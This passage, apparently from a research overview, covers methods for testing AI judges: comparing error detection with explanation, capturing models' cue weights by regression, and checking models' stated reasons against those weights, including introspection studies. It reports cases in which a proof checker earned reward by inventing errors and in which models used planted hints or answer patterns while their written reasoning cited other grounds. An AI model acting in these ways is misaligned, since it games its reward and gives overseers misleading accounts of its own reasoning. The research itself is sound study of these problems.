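| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 73.3% | 21.1% | 55.1% | 18.2 | 11.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.6% | 21.9% | 55.8% | 14.8 | 6.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.0% | 33.1% | 50.8% | 14.2 | −3.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.0% | 6.0% | 39.1% | 9.9 | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37.9% | 3.6% | 35.0% | 2.9 | 0.6 |

The negative figure for GPT-5.2 cannot be right, because it implies that the model explained more errors than it detected. The likely cause is the assumption that false alarms are guesses. Kong and colleagues distinguish fatal errors from slips that a small correction would fix, and they note that some models may penalize minor issues. A strict model that rejects a valid proof over a real but minor slip isn't guessing, so the formula subtracts too much. The true gap for each model probably lies between the raw and corrected figures, which is a reason to report both.

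A small gap is not necessarily a good sign. Claude Opus 4.8 has almost no gap because it rejected few proofs and nearly always gave the right reason when it did. Across the eleven models, those that rejected more invalid proofs generally had larger raw gaps. This is partly because they were more likely to reject any proof, but GPT-5.5 still has the largest gap after correcting for that. It may be detecting subtler errors that it can only partly explain.

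The choice of denominator can reverse the ranking of two models. *MMPCBench* (2026), which tests how models respond to flawed images and text, grades the diagnosis only where the model noticed a flaw. Under this rule, Claude Opus 4.8 would rank above GPT-5.5 on the proofs, because its reasons were right in 92% of its correct rejections, compared with 75% for GPT-5.5. That measure suits someone deciding whether to believe a given rejection. For finding errors, the relevant measure is the share of all invalid proofs whose flaws the model correctly explained, which was 55% for GPT-5.5 and 35% for Opus.

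The mismatch looks larger, but is harder to interpret, when quality is partly a matter of taste. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 19 models choose the better of two responses and list their five main reasons. Another model matched these one to one with the specific reasons human evaluators gave. The best models recovered only about 40% of the human reasons.

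OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini chose the human favorite about equally often, but o3-mini recovered almost 50% fewer of the reasons. In one case, the user had asked for advertisements of at most 100 characters, and both models chose the right response. o3 noticed that the other response broke the limit and left out the product's name. o3-mini praised the winner for its emoji and for a heading that read "Under 100 Characters", without checking whether that was true.

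The models may have chosen for different, equally good reasons, so the 40% does not mean that they failed to explain the other 60% of what they had detected. A second person would not have listed all of the first person's reasons either. The comparison between o3 and o3-mini is more reliable because both were measured against the same list.

Critiques can also improve while verdicts become no more accurate. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at the AI company DeepSeek noticed in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that a proof checker rewarded only for correct scores could earn full reward while inventing errors. After they also rewarded sound critiques, another model's average quality rating of the checker's critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of its scores did not change.

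Finally, the size of the gap depends on where the researcher looks for the critique. *RPCBench* (2026) tested seven reasoning models on requests for recommendations, some of which contained a false premise. In 27% of the responses whose reasoning identified the false premise, the final answer did not point it out. This share was 73% for one of the four groups of errors and between 12 and 23% for the others. A researcher who read only the final answers would count all of these responses as failures to write a critique, although the model had already written one in its reasoning.

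## Finding the cues that drive a model's verdicts

A model that rejects a faulty summary and names the right fault may still have rejected it mainly for another reason, such as its length. A researcher can check this the way psychologists checked doctors, by regressing many verdicts on the cues. With a model, the procedure has five steps:

1. List the cues that might influence the verdict, including ones that shouldn't.
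2. Build cases in which these cues vary independently.
3. Ask for each verdict in a fresh conversation, so that earlier cases and answers can't affect it.
4. Fit a separate regression for each model, linear for scores and logistic for yes-or-no verdicts.
5. Use the fitted equation to predict verdicts on cases it has not seen.

In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026) applied most of this procedure to twelve models. Each model made 3,024 choices among five invented hotels with randomly drawn prices, guest ratings and other attributes. On average, a rating of 4.7 instead of 3.9 raised a hotel's chance of being recommended by 31.6 percentage points, and a price of $249 instead of $129 lowered it by 30.0 points. A note that the management responds to reviews made no measurable difference. There were large differences between models. For example, an eco-certificate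 added 0.2 points for one model and 29.9 for another.

The British family doctors each judged 130 patients, which is a lot for a person. A model can easily judge that many without tiring, and in a fresh conversation it has no memory of having seen the same case with one detail changed.

Consistent choices are harder to interpret in models than in people. When Baig and colleagues showed eleven models the same hotels five times, eight models chose the same hotel every time, but this shows only that the same input gave the same output. Rewording the request is a better test, and the weights changed little when the wording did. Across nine wordings, the effect of a top rating had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points.

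### Four hundred summaries

Suppose a model scores 400 summaries for quality. The researcher has varied five cues independently and standardized both cues and scores, and the regression gives these weights:

| Cue | Captured weight | Weight squared |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claim | −.50 | .2500 |
| Length | +.40 | .1600 |
| Missing fact | −.30 | .0900 |
| Prestigious source label | +.25 | .0625 |
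| Grammar errors | −.05 | .0025 |

Because the cues are uncorrelated, the squared weights add up to the share of variance that the equation explains, 56.5%. The model penalizes the two serious faults, as it should. But length and the source label account for 22.25 of those 56.5 percentage points, so nearly two-fifths of the explained variance has nothing to do with faults.

The other 43.5% is noise or something the equation lacks, and scoring the summaries twice helps to separate the two. If the two sets of scores correlate at .90, noise accounts for about 10% of the variance. The remaining 33.5% is systematic and comes from cues nobody listed or from a rule that a weighted sum can't express.

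The number of cases determines how small a weight the researcher can detect. With n cases and k uncorrelated cues, the standard error of a standardized weight is

SE = √[(1 − R²) / (n − k − 1)]

The standard error here is √(.435 / 394), or about .033. The 95% confidence interval for grammar therefore runs from about −.12 to .02, so the researcher can't tell whether grammar matters. For an 80% chance of detecting a weight of .05, she would need about 1,400 summaries. A model can easily judge that many, although asking a doctor to do so would be impractical.

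### Choices in the design

Scores are convenient, but models tend to give only a few distinct values. Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, asked three current models to rate the writing in short documents from 0 to 10, to one decimal place. Three values made up 76% of Claude Sonnet 5.5's ratings. When ratings cluster like this, a cue with a small influence only changes how often the model gives one common value instead of another, and it takes many repetitions to detect that change.

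Paired choices force the model to separate items that it might have scored the same. The regression then uses the differences between the two items:

log [P(A) / P(B)] = b₀ + b₁(X₁ᴬ − X₁ᴮ) + … + bₖ(Xₖᴬ − Xₖᴮ)

If A is always the item shown first, b₀ measures how much the model favors the first position. In the hotel study, list order had almost no effect on most models' choices, but Gemini 2.0 Flash favored the first hotel by about 26 points. Paired choices also can't show whether a model would reject both options, as it might with two bad summaries. The best format is probably the one the model will be used with in practice, because the weights may not carry over to the other format.

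Invented cases make it easy to keep the cues independent, but people judge invented cases differently from real ones. In *The importance of representative design in judgment tasks*, a 2002 study of résumé screening, 40 recruiters judged either 60 real résumés or profiles listing the same information. The profiles produced better-fitting equations and more agreement among recruiters, but the recruiters also used the cues differently. A high R² can therefore result from the profiles' simplified format. With models, a good compromise is to start from real summaries and edit the cues into them.

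A weighted sum is a sensible first equation, and interactions take more data to detect. In simulations before the hotel study, the smallest effect the design could reliably detect was 2.3 points for the rating alone, but 5.4 for the interaction between rating and number of reviews. Detecting a 2.3-point interaction would take more than five times as many choices. The study did find an interaction, with a high rating counting for more when it was based on many reviews. Researchers should therefore test only the interactions they have reason to expect.

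Nobody has a complete list of the cues in free text. This is less of a problem with a table of hotel attributes, but even the hotel study had an unlisted cue in the hotels' names. Baig and colleagues drew the names from a pool of 40 chosen to be neutral, yet they had a small but detectable effect on the choices. With summaries, it helps to read the cases that the equation predicts worst and look for what they have in common. How the researcher measures each cue also matters. Chen and colleagues found that poor text measures made people's stated priorities look irrelevant to their ratings.

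### Changing one cue at a time

The alternative to regression is to change only one cue in a finished text and compare the model's verdicts on the two versions. A doctor would notice being asked to judge the same patient twice under different labels, but a model can judge each version without access to the other.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) asked six older models to choose the better of two responses. The researchers labeled one response as written in 1950 and the other as written in 2025, then swapped the labels. On factual questions, GPT-4o picked the first response 30 percentage points more often when it had the newer date. On creative writing, the shift for Claude 3 Haiku was 71 points. The text was identical in both conditions, so the dates must have caused these shifts.

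These are net figures, so opposite effects can cancel out. Popov took four documents he had written himself and changed only the filename given in the prompt, for example from "Document_from_Sergey" to "Document_from_Chen". He had each model rate every combination of document and filename 152 times. Gemini 4 Argon rated the Chen versions only 0.05 points lower on average, but it rated the Chen version of an exam answer 0.24 points higher and that of a book excerpt 0.35 points lower.

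Popov then repeated the experiment with 90 texts written by models. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, a little over 60% of the variance due to labels came from an effect that was the same across texts. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the share was 18%, so a regression with one weight for the label would miss most of the labels' effect on its ratings.

How the label reaches the model may matter too. In an exploratory check on the exam answer, the Claude label raised Sonnet's average rating from 3.56 to 4.25 when the filename was part of the prompt, but lowered it from 4.77 to 4.49 when Sonnet opened uploaded files. The check covered only one model and one document, and the surrounding software also differed, so the reversal may have another cause.

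A label is the easiest cue to change without changing anything else. Length is much harder, because added words also add content. *Judging the Judges* (2026), a study of bias in model judges, used Gemini 2.5 Flash to lengthen responses and acknowledges that the judges may have reacted to the quality of the filler. Shortening responses avoids filler but risks removing content. Changing hints about who is asking can also change other features of the prompt. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared several ways of conveying a user's race, such as dialect and earlier conversation. The choice of method explained 45% of the variance in the prompts' reading level, so a model could have been responding to the style of the prompt instead of to race.

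When the researcher has assigned the cues at random, regression and single edits should agree on average. In the invented example, suppose half of the summaries carry the prestigious label. The two halves are then two standard deviations apart on that cue, so adding the label should raise a summary's score by 2 × .25, or half a standard deviation.

If the cue has a clearly nonzero weight in the regression but editing it doesn't change the verdict, the weight probably reflects something else that occurs with the cue, which is common in natural texts. If editing the cue has an effect but its weight is near zero, the cue may have opposite effects in different texts, as with Chen's filename, or it may have hardly varied in the sample. Editing gives better evidence than the regression of what causes the verdicts in the edited texts. To learn how the model treats texts in general, the researcher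 needs a broad sample and should report the spread of the effects as well as their mean.

### Recognizing a cue and being moved by it

A cue can have no weight in a model's verdict because the model did not detect it or because the model detected it but did not use it. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, tried to distinguish these two cases in 13 models. In a typical scenario, two sources disagree about whether a binder is in the upper or the lower cabinet. One source was right in 7 of its 8 earlier reports and the other in 4 of 8.

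Zhang and colleagues wrote 500 such scenarios and sent each model 48 requests about each one. In one request, they asked which source had the better record. In another, sent in a separate conversation, they asked which location the evidence supported. They then swapped the two records, kept everything else the same, and measured how much the models' choices changed.

They measured other cues in the same way. To test independence, they varied whether the reports came from separate observations or a single one, and crossed this with two levels each of source history and evidence quality. They also varied when the reported event happened and which report came first in the text. The table gives results for seven models on the 300 most tightly matched scenarios. Effects are in percentage points, and a negative order effect means the model favored the report that came later in the text.

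| Model | Recognized the better record | Swapping the records | Independent evidence | Event time | Text order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0.4 | 44.2 | −8.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 | 8.7 | 52.3 | −43.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 70.2 | 68.2 | −13.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 55.0 | 25.3 | −2.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 18.3 | 58.0 | 5.7 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 26.9 | 87.0 | 1.0 |
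| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 0.7 | 99.8 | −0.2 |

All seven models could identify the source with the better record, but swapping the records changed every choice GPT-6 Sol made and none of Qwen3.8-27B's. Qwen3.5-27B's choices depended far more on which report came last. When a trusted record determined the answer, these models were right at least 96% of the time, so a test with clear answers would hardly have distinguished them.

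The question about records tells the Qwen models to compare the sources' records, but the models may never have made that comparison when asked only about the binder. The results therefore don't establish that they had identified the better source and failed to use that information. Qwen3.5-27B also made errors in reading the records. It never recognized that two sources had equal records, and it recovered both exact counts only 54.5% of the time. The Qwen models ran without extended reasoning, while the commercial models used their providers' settings, which may explain some of the difference between the two groups.

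A further experiment fits the idea that the comparison was missing. When Zhang and colleagues restated the relevant facts just before the final question, the effect of swapping records in Qwen3.5-27B rose from 1.0 to 25.6 points. Reorganizing the facts by source made no further difference, but adding a general rule about how to weigh evidence raised the effect to 64.4 points. In the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, the effect stayed below 1 point throughout. Irrelevant padding also cut the effect of text order in Qwen3.5-27B from 41.8 to 16.0 points, so captured weights depend on the prompt as well as the model.

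The weight a model gives a cue can also depend on the other cues in the case. Independent evidence moved GPT-6 Sol's verdicts by 0.7 points in the design that crossed it with source history and quality, but by 42.3 points in a simpler comparison. This is probably because source history alone moved the verdicts by 94.3 points in the crossed design, leaving little room for independence to change them. That can't be the whole explanation, because independence moved Qwen3.5-27B's verdicts by 8.7 points in the crossed design and 58.7 in the simpler comparison, and source history had little effect on that model in either.

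Interactions were also large in some models and absent in others. In Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3, the influence of a source's history depended heavily on whether the evidence was independent, but the two models differed in the direction of the effect. In the Qwen models, adding interactions to the equation hardly improved its predictions on held-out scenarios. A researcher who tested only the Qwen models might conclude that a weighted sum is always enough.

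### Comparing a model's policy with an organization's

Once a researcher has estimated how much weight a model gives each cue, she can compare these weights with those of the people whose decisions the model is supposed to reproduce. Weller and Barkett (2026) made this comparison in *Whose Alignment?*, using 1,000 rulings of the European Court of Human Rights on the right to a fair trial, half of which had found a violation. GPT-5.4-mini coded each case on 45 yes-or-no features, such as ones about delay or access to counsel. Ten models then decided the cases, and Weller and Barkett fitted the same kind of logistic regression to the court's decisions and to each model's.

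They compared the two lists of weights by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the weights are in the same proportions, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite:

cos θ = (b_court · b_model) / (‖b_court‖ ‖b_model‖)

The models' similarity to the court ranged from −0.21 for GPT-5.4-nano to 0.84 for GPT-5.4-mini. Telling the models how strongly the court had weighted each feature raised GPT-5.4-nano's similarity by 0.91, but made little difference to models that already matched the court well.

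The similarity of a model's weights to the court's correlated with its accuracy at 0.85. This correlation is less informative than it sounds, because agreeing with the court on more cases tends by itself to make a model's weights similar to the court's.

In the second study, five models rated 1,000 German credit applicants described by 20 cues, and Weller and Barkett compared the weights each model gave the cues with the weights behind the historical ratings. On a balanced set of 600 applicants, the similarity between a model's weights and the historical ones ranged from −0.25 to 0.06, and the models were right 44 to 54% of the time. A regression on the historical ratings was right 71.5% of the time. Models with similar accuracy could also behave very differently. DeepSeek-v3.2 approved 5.5% of the applicants and GPT-5.4-mini approved 68%, yet their accuracies were within about four points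 of each other.

Regressions predicted the models' decisions very well, with AUCs from .91 to .94. In the lens model's terms, the models were consistent judges whose weights did not match the target. Laubrock found the same problem in models judging who wrote a text. But a poor match isn't necessarily a defect here, because the historical ratings gave weight to applicants' sex and foreign-worker status. When Weller and Barkett described the historical policy to the models, the models gave more weight to cues such as the applicant's checking account but did not adopt more of the historical weight on sex or foreign-worker status.

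### Correlated cues, missing cues and mechanisms

The cues in real court cases and loan applications are correlated with one another, which makes estimates of their weights less certain than those from a designed experiment. If two cues in the invented example correlated at .90, the standard errors of their weights would more than double, from .033 to .076. The regression might then assign nearly all the weight to one cue in one sample and split it between both in the next.

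Raw weights are safer than standardized weights for comparing a model's policy across two sets of texts. A raw weight is the change in rating per unit of a cue, such as points lost per unsupported claim. *Measuring the importance of cues in policy capturing* (1982) captured the policies of 14 people under three patterns of correlation among the cues. The standardized weights changed with the pattern, but the raw weights did not change significantly.

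Leaving out a cue is most harmful when it correlates with one that stays in. Suppose the researcher forgets the source label. If the label is independent of the other cues, their weights stay the same and the explained variance falls from 56.5% to 50.25%. But if prestigious sources also tend to write longer summaries, with a correlation of .60, the weight for length will include part of the label's influence, rising from .40 to .40 + .60 × .25, or .55. The researcher could detect this error by changing only the label, but not by testing predictions on held-out summaries, because the same correlation is present there.

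Weller and Barkett acknowledge that their weights cover only the features they coded, and that a different set could have changed the similarities. The court's equation had an AUC of only .71, so the 45 features may have missed a lot.

Even a complete list of cues and an excellent fit would not show how the model reached its verdicts, because different processes can produce the same numbers, as Hoffman pointed out about human judges. Testing the model on new combinations of cues can still rule out some processes. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, gave four models a passage and an image that supported different answers to a question. They blurred the image or scrambled words in the passage, and fitted a weighted sum to the cases where at most one of them was degraded.

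The sum then predicted the models' leanings when both sources were degraded, with an R² between .69 and .86. Adding an interaction term barely improved the prediction. A rule that followed whichever source gave the more confident answer did much worse, with an R² between .45 and .61, so the models were evidently blending the two sources.

Barua and colleagues also measured each model's leaning with the passage alone and with the image alone. This let them distinguish the strength of each source's evidence from the weight the model gave that source. A model could weight the image more heavily and still follow the passage because the passage offered stronger evidence.

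Each weight in the invented example combines how often the model notices a fault with how serious it considers that fault. A missing fact has a weight of −.30 and an unsupported claim −.50. The model might consider missing facts less serious, or it might notice them less often. Suppose the two faults are equally common and the model considers them equally serious, but it notices every unsupported claim and only 60% of the missing facts. The average penalty for a missing fact would then be .60 × .50 = .30, the same as in the example. The regression can't distinguish these explanations, so the researcher has to test separately how often the model detects a missing fact.

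## Scoring a model's own account of its reasons

After estimating how much weight a model gives each factor in its verdicts, a researcher can ask the model for its reasons and compare them with those weights, as psychologists did with doctors. The result depends partly on how she asks.

### Ways of asking

The simplest way to score a model's account of its reasons is to read the rationale it writes with its verdict. Users see this rationale, so its accuracy matters most in practice. But someone has to decide which cues the rationale mentions, and a short rationale omits some cues for lack of room. A judge model limited to two sentences might use both to describe the worst error and not mention length, even if length also affected its verdict.

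Numerical weights avoid this problem, because the model has to give a number for every cue. *Self-Interpretability*, a 2025 study described below, used a scale from −100 to 100, which shows the direction of each influence as well as its size. *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2025) instead had a model pick the topics relevant to a forecast and give them positive weights that sum to 100. Those weights show how important the model considers each topic, but not whether the topic pushed the forecast up or down. Any list of cues also gives hints, so a model that would never have mentioned the source label may give it a small weight because it is on the list.

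People who misstate how much weight they give each factor in a judgment can often still pick out their own captured policy, the set of weights fitted to their actual judgments, from among other people's. A model version of this test would show the model several lists of weights, one fitted to its own verdicts and the others fitted to different models' verdicts on the same cases. Researchers do not appear to have tried this. The other lists would have to look equally sensible, or the model could succeed by picking the weights a good judge ought to use.

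The researcher can also ask the model to predict its verdict after a change, for example whether it would still reject a summary half as long. She then makes the change and compares the prediction with the actual verdict, which doesn't require a regression. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) defines introspection similarly, as forming accurate beliefs about one's own policy. However, a model may predict correctly by working out the new verdict when asked, which would show that it can apply its policy but not that it can describe it.

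*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) compared two ways of asking models what drove the same choices. Four models, each with and without extended reasoning, chose between two drugs, policies or software packages that differed on four attributes. A regression fitted to earlier choices predicted 80.4% of new ones and identified the attribute that contributed most to each. When the models named the most important attribute right after choosing, they agreed with the regression 61.0% of the time. When they scored every attribute in a fresh conversation, the highest-scoring attribute matched the regression's 61.3% of the time. The format made little difference overall, as was also true of the seven questionnaires Cook and Stewart gave to people.

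Many of the mismatches occurred when the top two attributes contributed almost equally. The models named a different attribute from the regression in 42% of those cases, but in only 11% of cases where one attribute was clearly ahead. Freedman and Toni also tested 314 mismatches by deleting one attribute from both options. Deleting the regression's attribute changed the choice 59% of the time, compared with 36% for the attribute the model had named. The regression was therefore the better guide to what influenced the choices, although some would have changed anyway because the models were not fully consistent.

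### Why the account needs its own conversation

A model with access to its earlier verdicts can infer its policy from them, as an outsider would. If it has passed three long summaries and rejected three short ones, it can use that pattern alone to report that it favors length.

A model's account can also influence its verdicts. If the model writes that only accuracy matters, that statement becomes part of the prompt for its next verdict, and the model may then judge by accuracy. The account would be true only because the researcher had asked for it. Collecting verdicts and accounts in separate conversations prevents both problems.

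When a model is asked to explain its reasons separately from giving a verdict, it describes how it would decide such cases, not why it gave a particular verdict. Users read an ordinary rationale together with the verdict, so researchers should test the two together, though an accurate rationale produced this way is weak evidence of self-knowledge.

### Omissions and false claims

Suppose the invented judge of 400 summaries now rates the influence of each cue from −10 to 10, in a fresh conversation.

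| Cue | Captured weight | Share of explained variance | Stated weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claim | −.50 | 44% | −9 |
| Missing fact | −.30 | 16% | −8 |
| Length | +.40 | 28% | 0 |
| Prestigious source label | +.25 | 11% | 0 |
| Grammar errors | −.05 | 0.4% | −6 |

The stated and captured weights correlate at .97, but this overstates the model's self-insight. Its account assigns no influence to length or the source label, which contribute 39% of the explained variance, and gives a large weight to grammar, which hardly affected the scores. If we ignore the signs of the weights, the correlation falls to .10.

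The signed correlation is so high because it compares each weight with the average of its list. The average stated weight is −4.6, so a stated weight of 0 counts as well above average, which happens to fit the positive captured weights of length and the source label. If the researcher had recorded brevity instead of length, the verdicts and the account would have been the same, but brevity's captured weight would have been −.40 and the correlation would have dropped to .50.

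Correlating the sizes doesn't solve the problem, because it ignores direction. A model that reported rewarding unsupported claims would get the same .10. A single number also can't show whether an account left out real influences or included false ones, so the two errors need separate scores.

An account is incomplete if it omits a factor that influenced the decision, and unsound if it cites one that did not. Incompleteness can be measured as the share of explained variance from cues with a stated weight of zero, which is 39% here. Unsoundness can be measured as the share of total stated weight given to cues with no meaningful influence, which is 26% here because grammar received 6 of the 23 points.

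A model can do well on one of these scores by doing badly on the other. It omits nothing if it cites every cue on the list, and it probably claims nothing false if it cites only its most obvious reason. The family doctors in the cholesterol study tended to claim too much.

The researcher should decide in advance how small a weight counts as no influence. The confidence interval for grammar ran from −.12 to .02, so the claim about grammar is unsound if the limit is .15 in either direction, but the data are inconclusive if the limit is .10.

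### Correcting for unreliable measures

Both lists of weights contain noise, which makes them agree less than the underlying policy and account do. Psychologists have a standard correction for this. It uses the reliability of each measure, meaning the correlation between two separate measurements of the same thing, such as weights captured from two sets of verdicts:

corrected r = observed r / √(reliability of stated weights × reliability of captured weights)

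Random noise spreads out the numbers in each list without making the lists agree more. With a reliability of .8, only 80% of the variance is real. Dividing by the square root removes the effect of the extra spread.

For example, if the observed correlation is .54 and the reliabilities are .8 and .7, the corrected correlation is .54 / √.56, or .72.

The researcher should vary the cases and the wording when estimating the reliabilities, because repeating an identical prompt would inflate the estimates. When reliability is close to zero, as it was for the individual weights in the PRISM data, the correction produces meaningless values, sometimes above 1. It also can't fix a regression that assumes the wrong kind of rule.

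The corrected figure measures how well the model's stable account matches its stable policy. A single report also contains noise, so the uncorrected figure is a better guide to how much a user should trust that report.

### Random preferences in GPT-4o

A model can accurately describe its policy just by saying what most people want. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, ruled this out by training random preferences into OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They invented 100 characters, each of whom chose between items of one kind. Macbeth chose between condos, for example, and Thor chose between refrigerators. The options differed on five attributes, each with a random weight between −100 and 100, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones.

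The experiment then had three steps:

1. Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 50 choices by each character, 5,000 in all. The weights never appeared in the training data.
2. The models made 50 new choices for each character, each in a separate conversation. A regression on these choices gave the learned weights, which correlated with the intended ones at .84 for GPT-4o and .87 for GPT-4o-mini.
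3. In other conversations, the models considered a pair of options as the character but reported only how heavily they were weighting each attribute. Plunkett and colleagues averaged ten such reports per character.

The stated weights correlated with the learned weights at .54 for GPT-4o and .50 for GPT-4o-mini. Without the fine-tuning, the models' stated weights correlated with the same learned weights at only .10 and −.01, so general knowledge about condos or Macbeth can't explain the result.

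In a further experiment, Plunkett and colleagues trained the models to report accurately. They gave each model the correct weights for 50 of the characters, one example per character, and tested it on the other 50. They swapped the two halves and averaged the results. The correlations rose to .74 and .75. Each test used only characters left out of the training, so the models had learned something more general than a list of answers.

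The last experiment used 100 new characters for whom the models had no trained preferences. The models instead relied on their native weights, which are their existing assumptions about what a character would want, such as what Jean Valjean would want in a cereal. Training on accurate reports about the original characters raised the correlation between stated and native weights from .46 to .71 for GPT-4o and from .40 to .70 for GPT-4o-mini.

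This matters in practice because developers mostly want to know about influences that nobody deliberately trained in. But native preferences are not random, so a model could describe many of them from common sense. The training may also have taught the models to use the scale better. Researchers could test this by asking a different model for its reports and scoring them against the same native weights.

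Plunkett and colleagues point out that their highest correlations are close to the .80 that Morris and colleagues found for people choosing homes. The comparison is loose, since the people had no training in reporting and the first two experiments did not involve the models' own preferences. Plunkett and colleagues also say they don't know whether the models were introspecting. Fine-tuning on the choices might have created a separate tendency to give the right reports.

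### Later models

GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini date from 2024 and are far behind current models. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the first experiment on open models in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, though their replication is not fully independent. They trained five sizes of Qwen3 on 100 characters' choices but did not train them to report their preferences. All five learned to choose well, with correlations of about .9 between learned and intended weights, but only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, began to give accurate reports. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models tended to report the reverse of their actual preferences, which Atkinson and colleagues can't explain.

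In a second, tuned version of the 32-billion-parameter model, accurate reports came much later than good choices. After 1,000 training steps, its learned weights correlated with the intended ones at .82, but its reports correlated with the learned weights at only .25. After 3,000 steps, the figures were .92 and .83. The .83 may be somewhat inflated, because Atkinson and colleagues chose the training settings partly based on how accurate the reports were. They also found accurate reports in the 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4, but there the reports did not lag behind the choices in the same way.

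A model can therefore follow a policy consistently long before it can state that policy. This also makes the original .54 hard to generalize, since more or less training might have given a very different figure.

Models do much worse at describing tendencies that nobody trained into them. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested nine models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and ran those three both with and without reasoning. The models predicted how often they would, for example, give up a correct answer under pressure. Their predictions correlated with their actual behavior at .04 when they were given a description of the situation and at .24 when they saw the exact test questions.

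Asking the same questions about "capable AI agents in general" gave a correlation of .28, and averaging other models' predictions about themselves gave a still higher one, .35. Like those of the readers in Nisbett and Bellows's job experiment, the models' self-descriptions were no more informative than a stranger's. Larger models' self-descriptions were not detectably more informative. When given only a description, however, models estimated their own rate of harmful behavior at 15 percentage points below that of AI agents in general.

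These results don't contradict those of Plunkett and colleagues, because Blandfort and Pawar measured rates of behavior, not cue weights. They point out that a rate across many situations may not be represented in any single run of the model. A strong trained preference about one character's condos is probably easier to report. But the results are a reason not to assume that a model that can report trained preferences can also describe its ordinary habits.

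### What an outsider could know

Researchers disagree about whether such reports count as introspection. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) proposes a lightweight definition in which a report counts if it gives insight into the model's workings and is based on the model's internal activity at the time. Others also require privileged access, a way of knowing one's own states that outsiders don't have. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which a person can notice without observing her own behavior.

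*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) defends the stricter definition with an experiment on temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. Models judged the temperature used to generate their own text no better than other models did, so any success would have come from general knowledge of what high-temperature text looks like.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, found similar problems in two other kinds of experiment. In one, models had predicted labels that researchers derived from the models' activations, but simple classifiers that saw only the input words did equally well. In the other, models had detected when researchers planted a concept in their activations. Singh and colleagues added a condition in which the prompt itself pushed the model toward a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often reported this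 as tampering with their activations too, so they may have detected only that something was unusual.

Singh and colleagues call the experiments with random preferences "the most carefully controlled positive result in this literature", but did not rerun them. They accept that the models could not have inferred the weights from the prompt or from their own earlier choices, but object that introspection also requires a representation of the decision process. Fine-tuning might instead have stored a fact such as "Macbeth likes low ceilings", which the model later looks up. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) is more favorable, citing evidence that models' awareness of their trained tendencies comes at least partly from an introspective mechanism.

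There is another difficulty, which Singh and colleagues mention in a footnote. Plunkett and colleagues measured the learned weights by watching the models choose, so an outsider can evidently find them out. Whether the models' access is privileged then depends on what we allow the outsider to see:

- **Only general knowledge:** The models did far better than this outsider, represented by the original models with their correlations of .10 and −.01.
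- **The same prompt:** The prompt contains the attributes but not the weights, so this outsider could do no better.
- **As many of the model's choices as she wants:** This outsider can run the regression herself. No report can beat her, because the regression defines the right answer.

The last comparison is unfair unless both sides have similar resources. *Privileged Self-Access Matters* requires a report to be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. The models gave ten reports per character, so a fair comparison might give the outsider about ten choices per character, from which a regression could estimate five weights only roughly. The reports might well be more accurate, but Plunkett and colleagues didn't make this comparison.

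*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) summarizes the closest existing test, by Felix Binder and colleagues. A model predicted its own behavior more accurately than a second model, trained on the first one's outputs, predicted it. The comparison is similar to the observer control that Morris and colleagues used with people. But as Singh and colleagues note, the first model could have succeeded by simulating its own answer, which doesn't require knowing its reasons.

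Atkinson and colleagues looked inside the models for evidence that reports and choices have a common cause. They trained pairs of small add-on modules, each holding one new character's preferences, and estimated how much each part of a module contributed to choosing and to reporting. Modules that produced accurate reports used more of the same parts for both tasks, with an average similarity of .34, compared with .08 for modules that produced inaccurate ones. When the researchers activated only the parts most important for one task, inaccurate modules needed 8 to 12 times as many parts as accurate ones to recover the same share of their effect on the other task.

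This suggests that accurate reports draw on the same stored preferences as the choices. But all the accurate modules were built on a longer-trained version of the model, so the extra training could explain part of the difference. The two groups' scores overlapped, so the method doesn't yet show whether an individual report is trustworthy. A shared store of preferences is also compatible with the view that the model looks up a fact about Macbeth.

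A developer who can capture the weights herself can check whether the account is accurate, so she doesn't need to settle the dispute. Privileged access matters when she can't check, because reports that are accurate only where an outsider could have guessed the answer offer little help when she has no other source.

### Influences that judges do not mention

The reports so far answered a direct question about weights, but other research examines what models disclose without being asked. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice examples in which the correct answer always came first. The models followed the pattern, but their written reasoning justified the answers on other grounds. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues planted hints to the answer in prompts for newer reasoning models. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), models used such hints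 but acknowledged them in only a minority of their reasoning traces.

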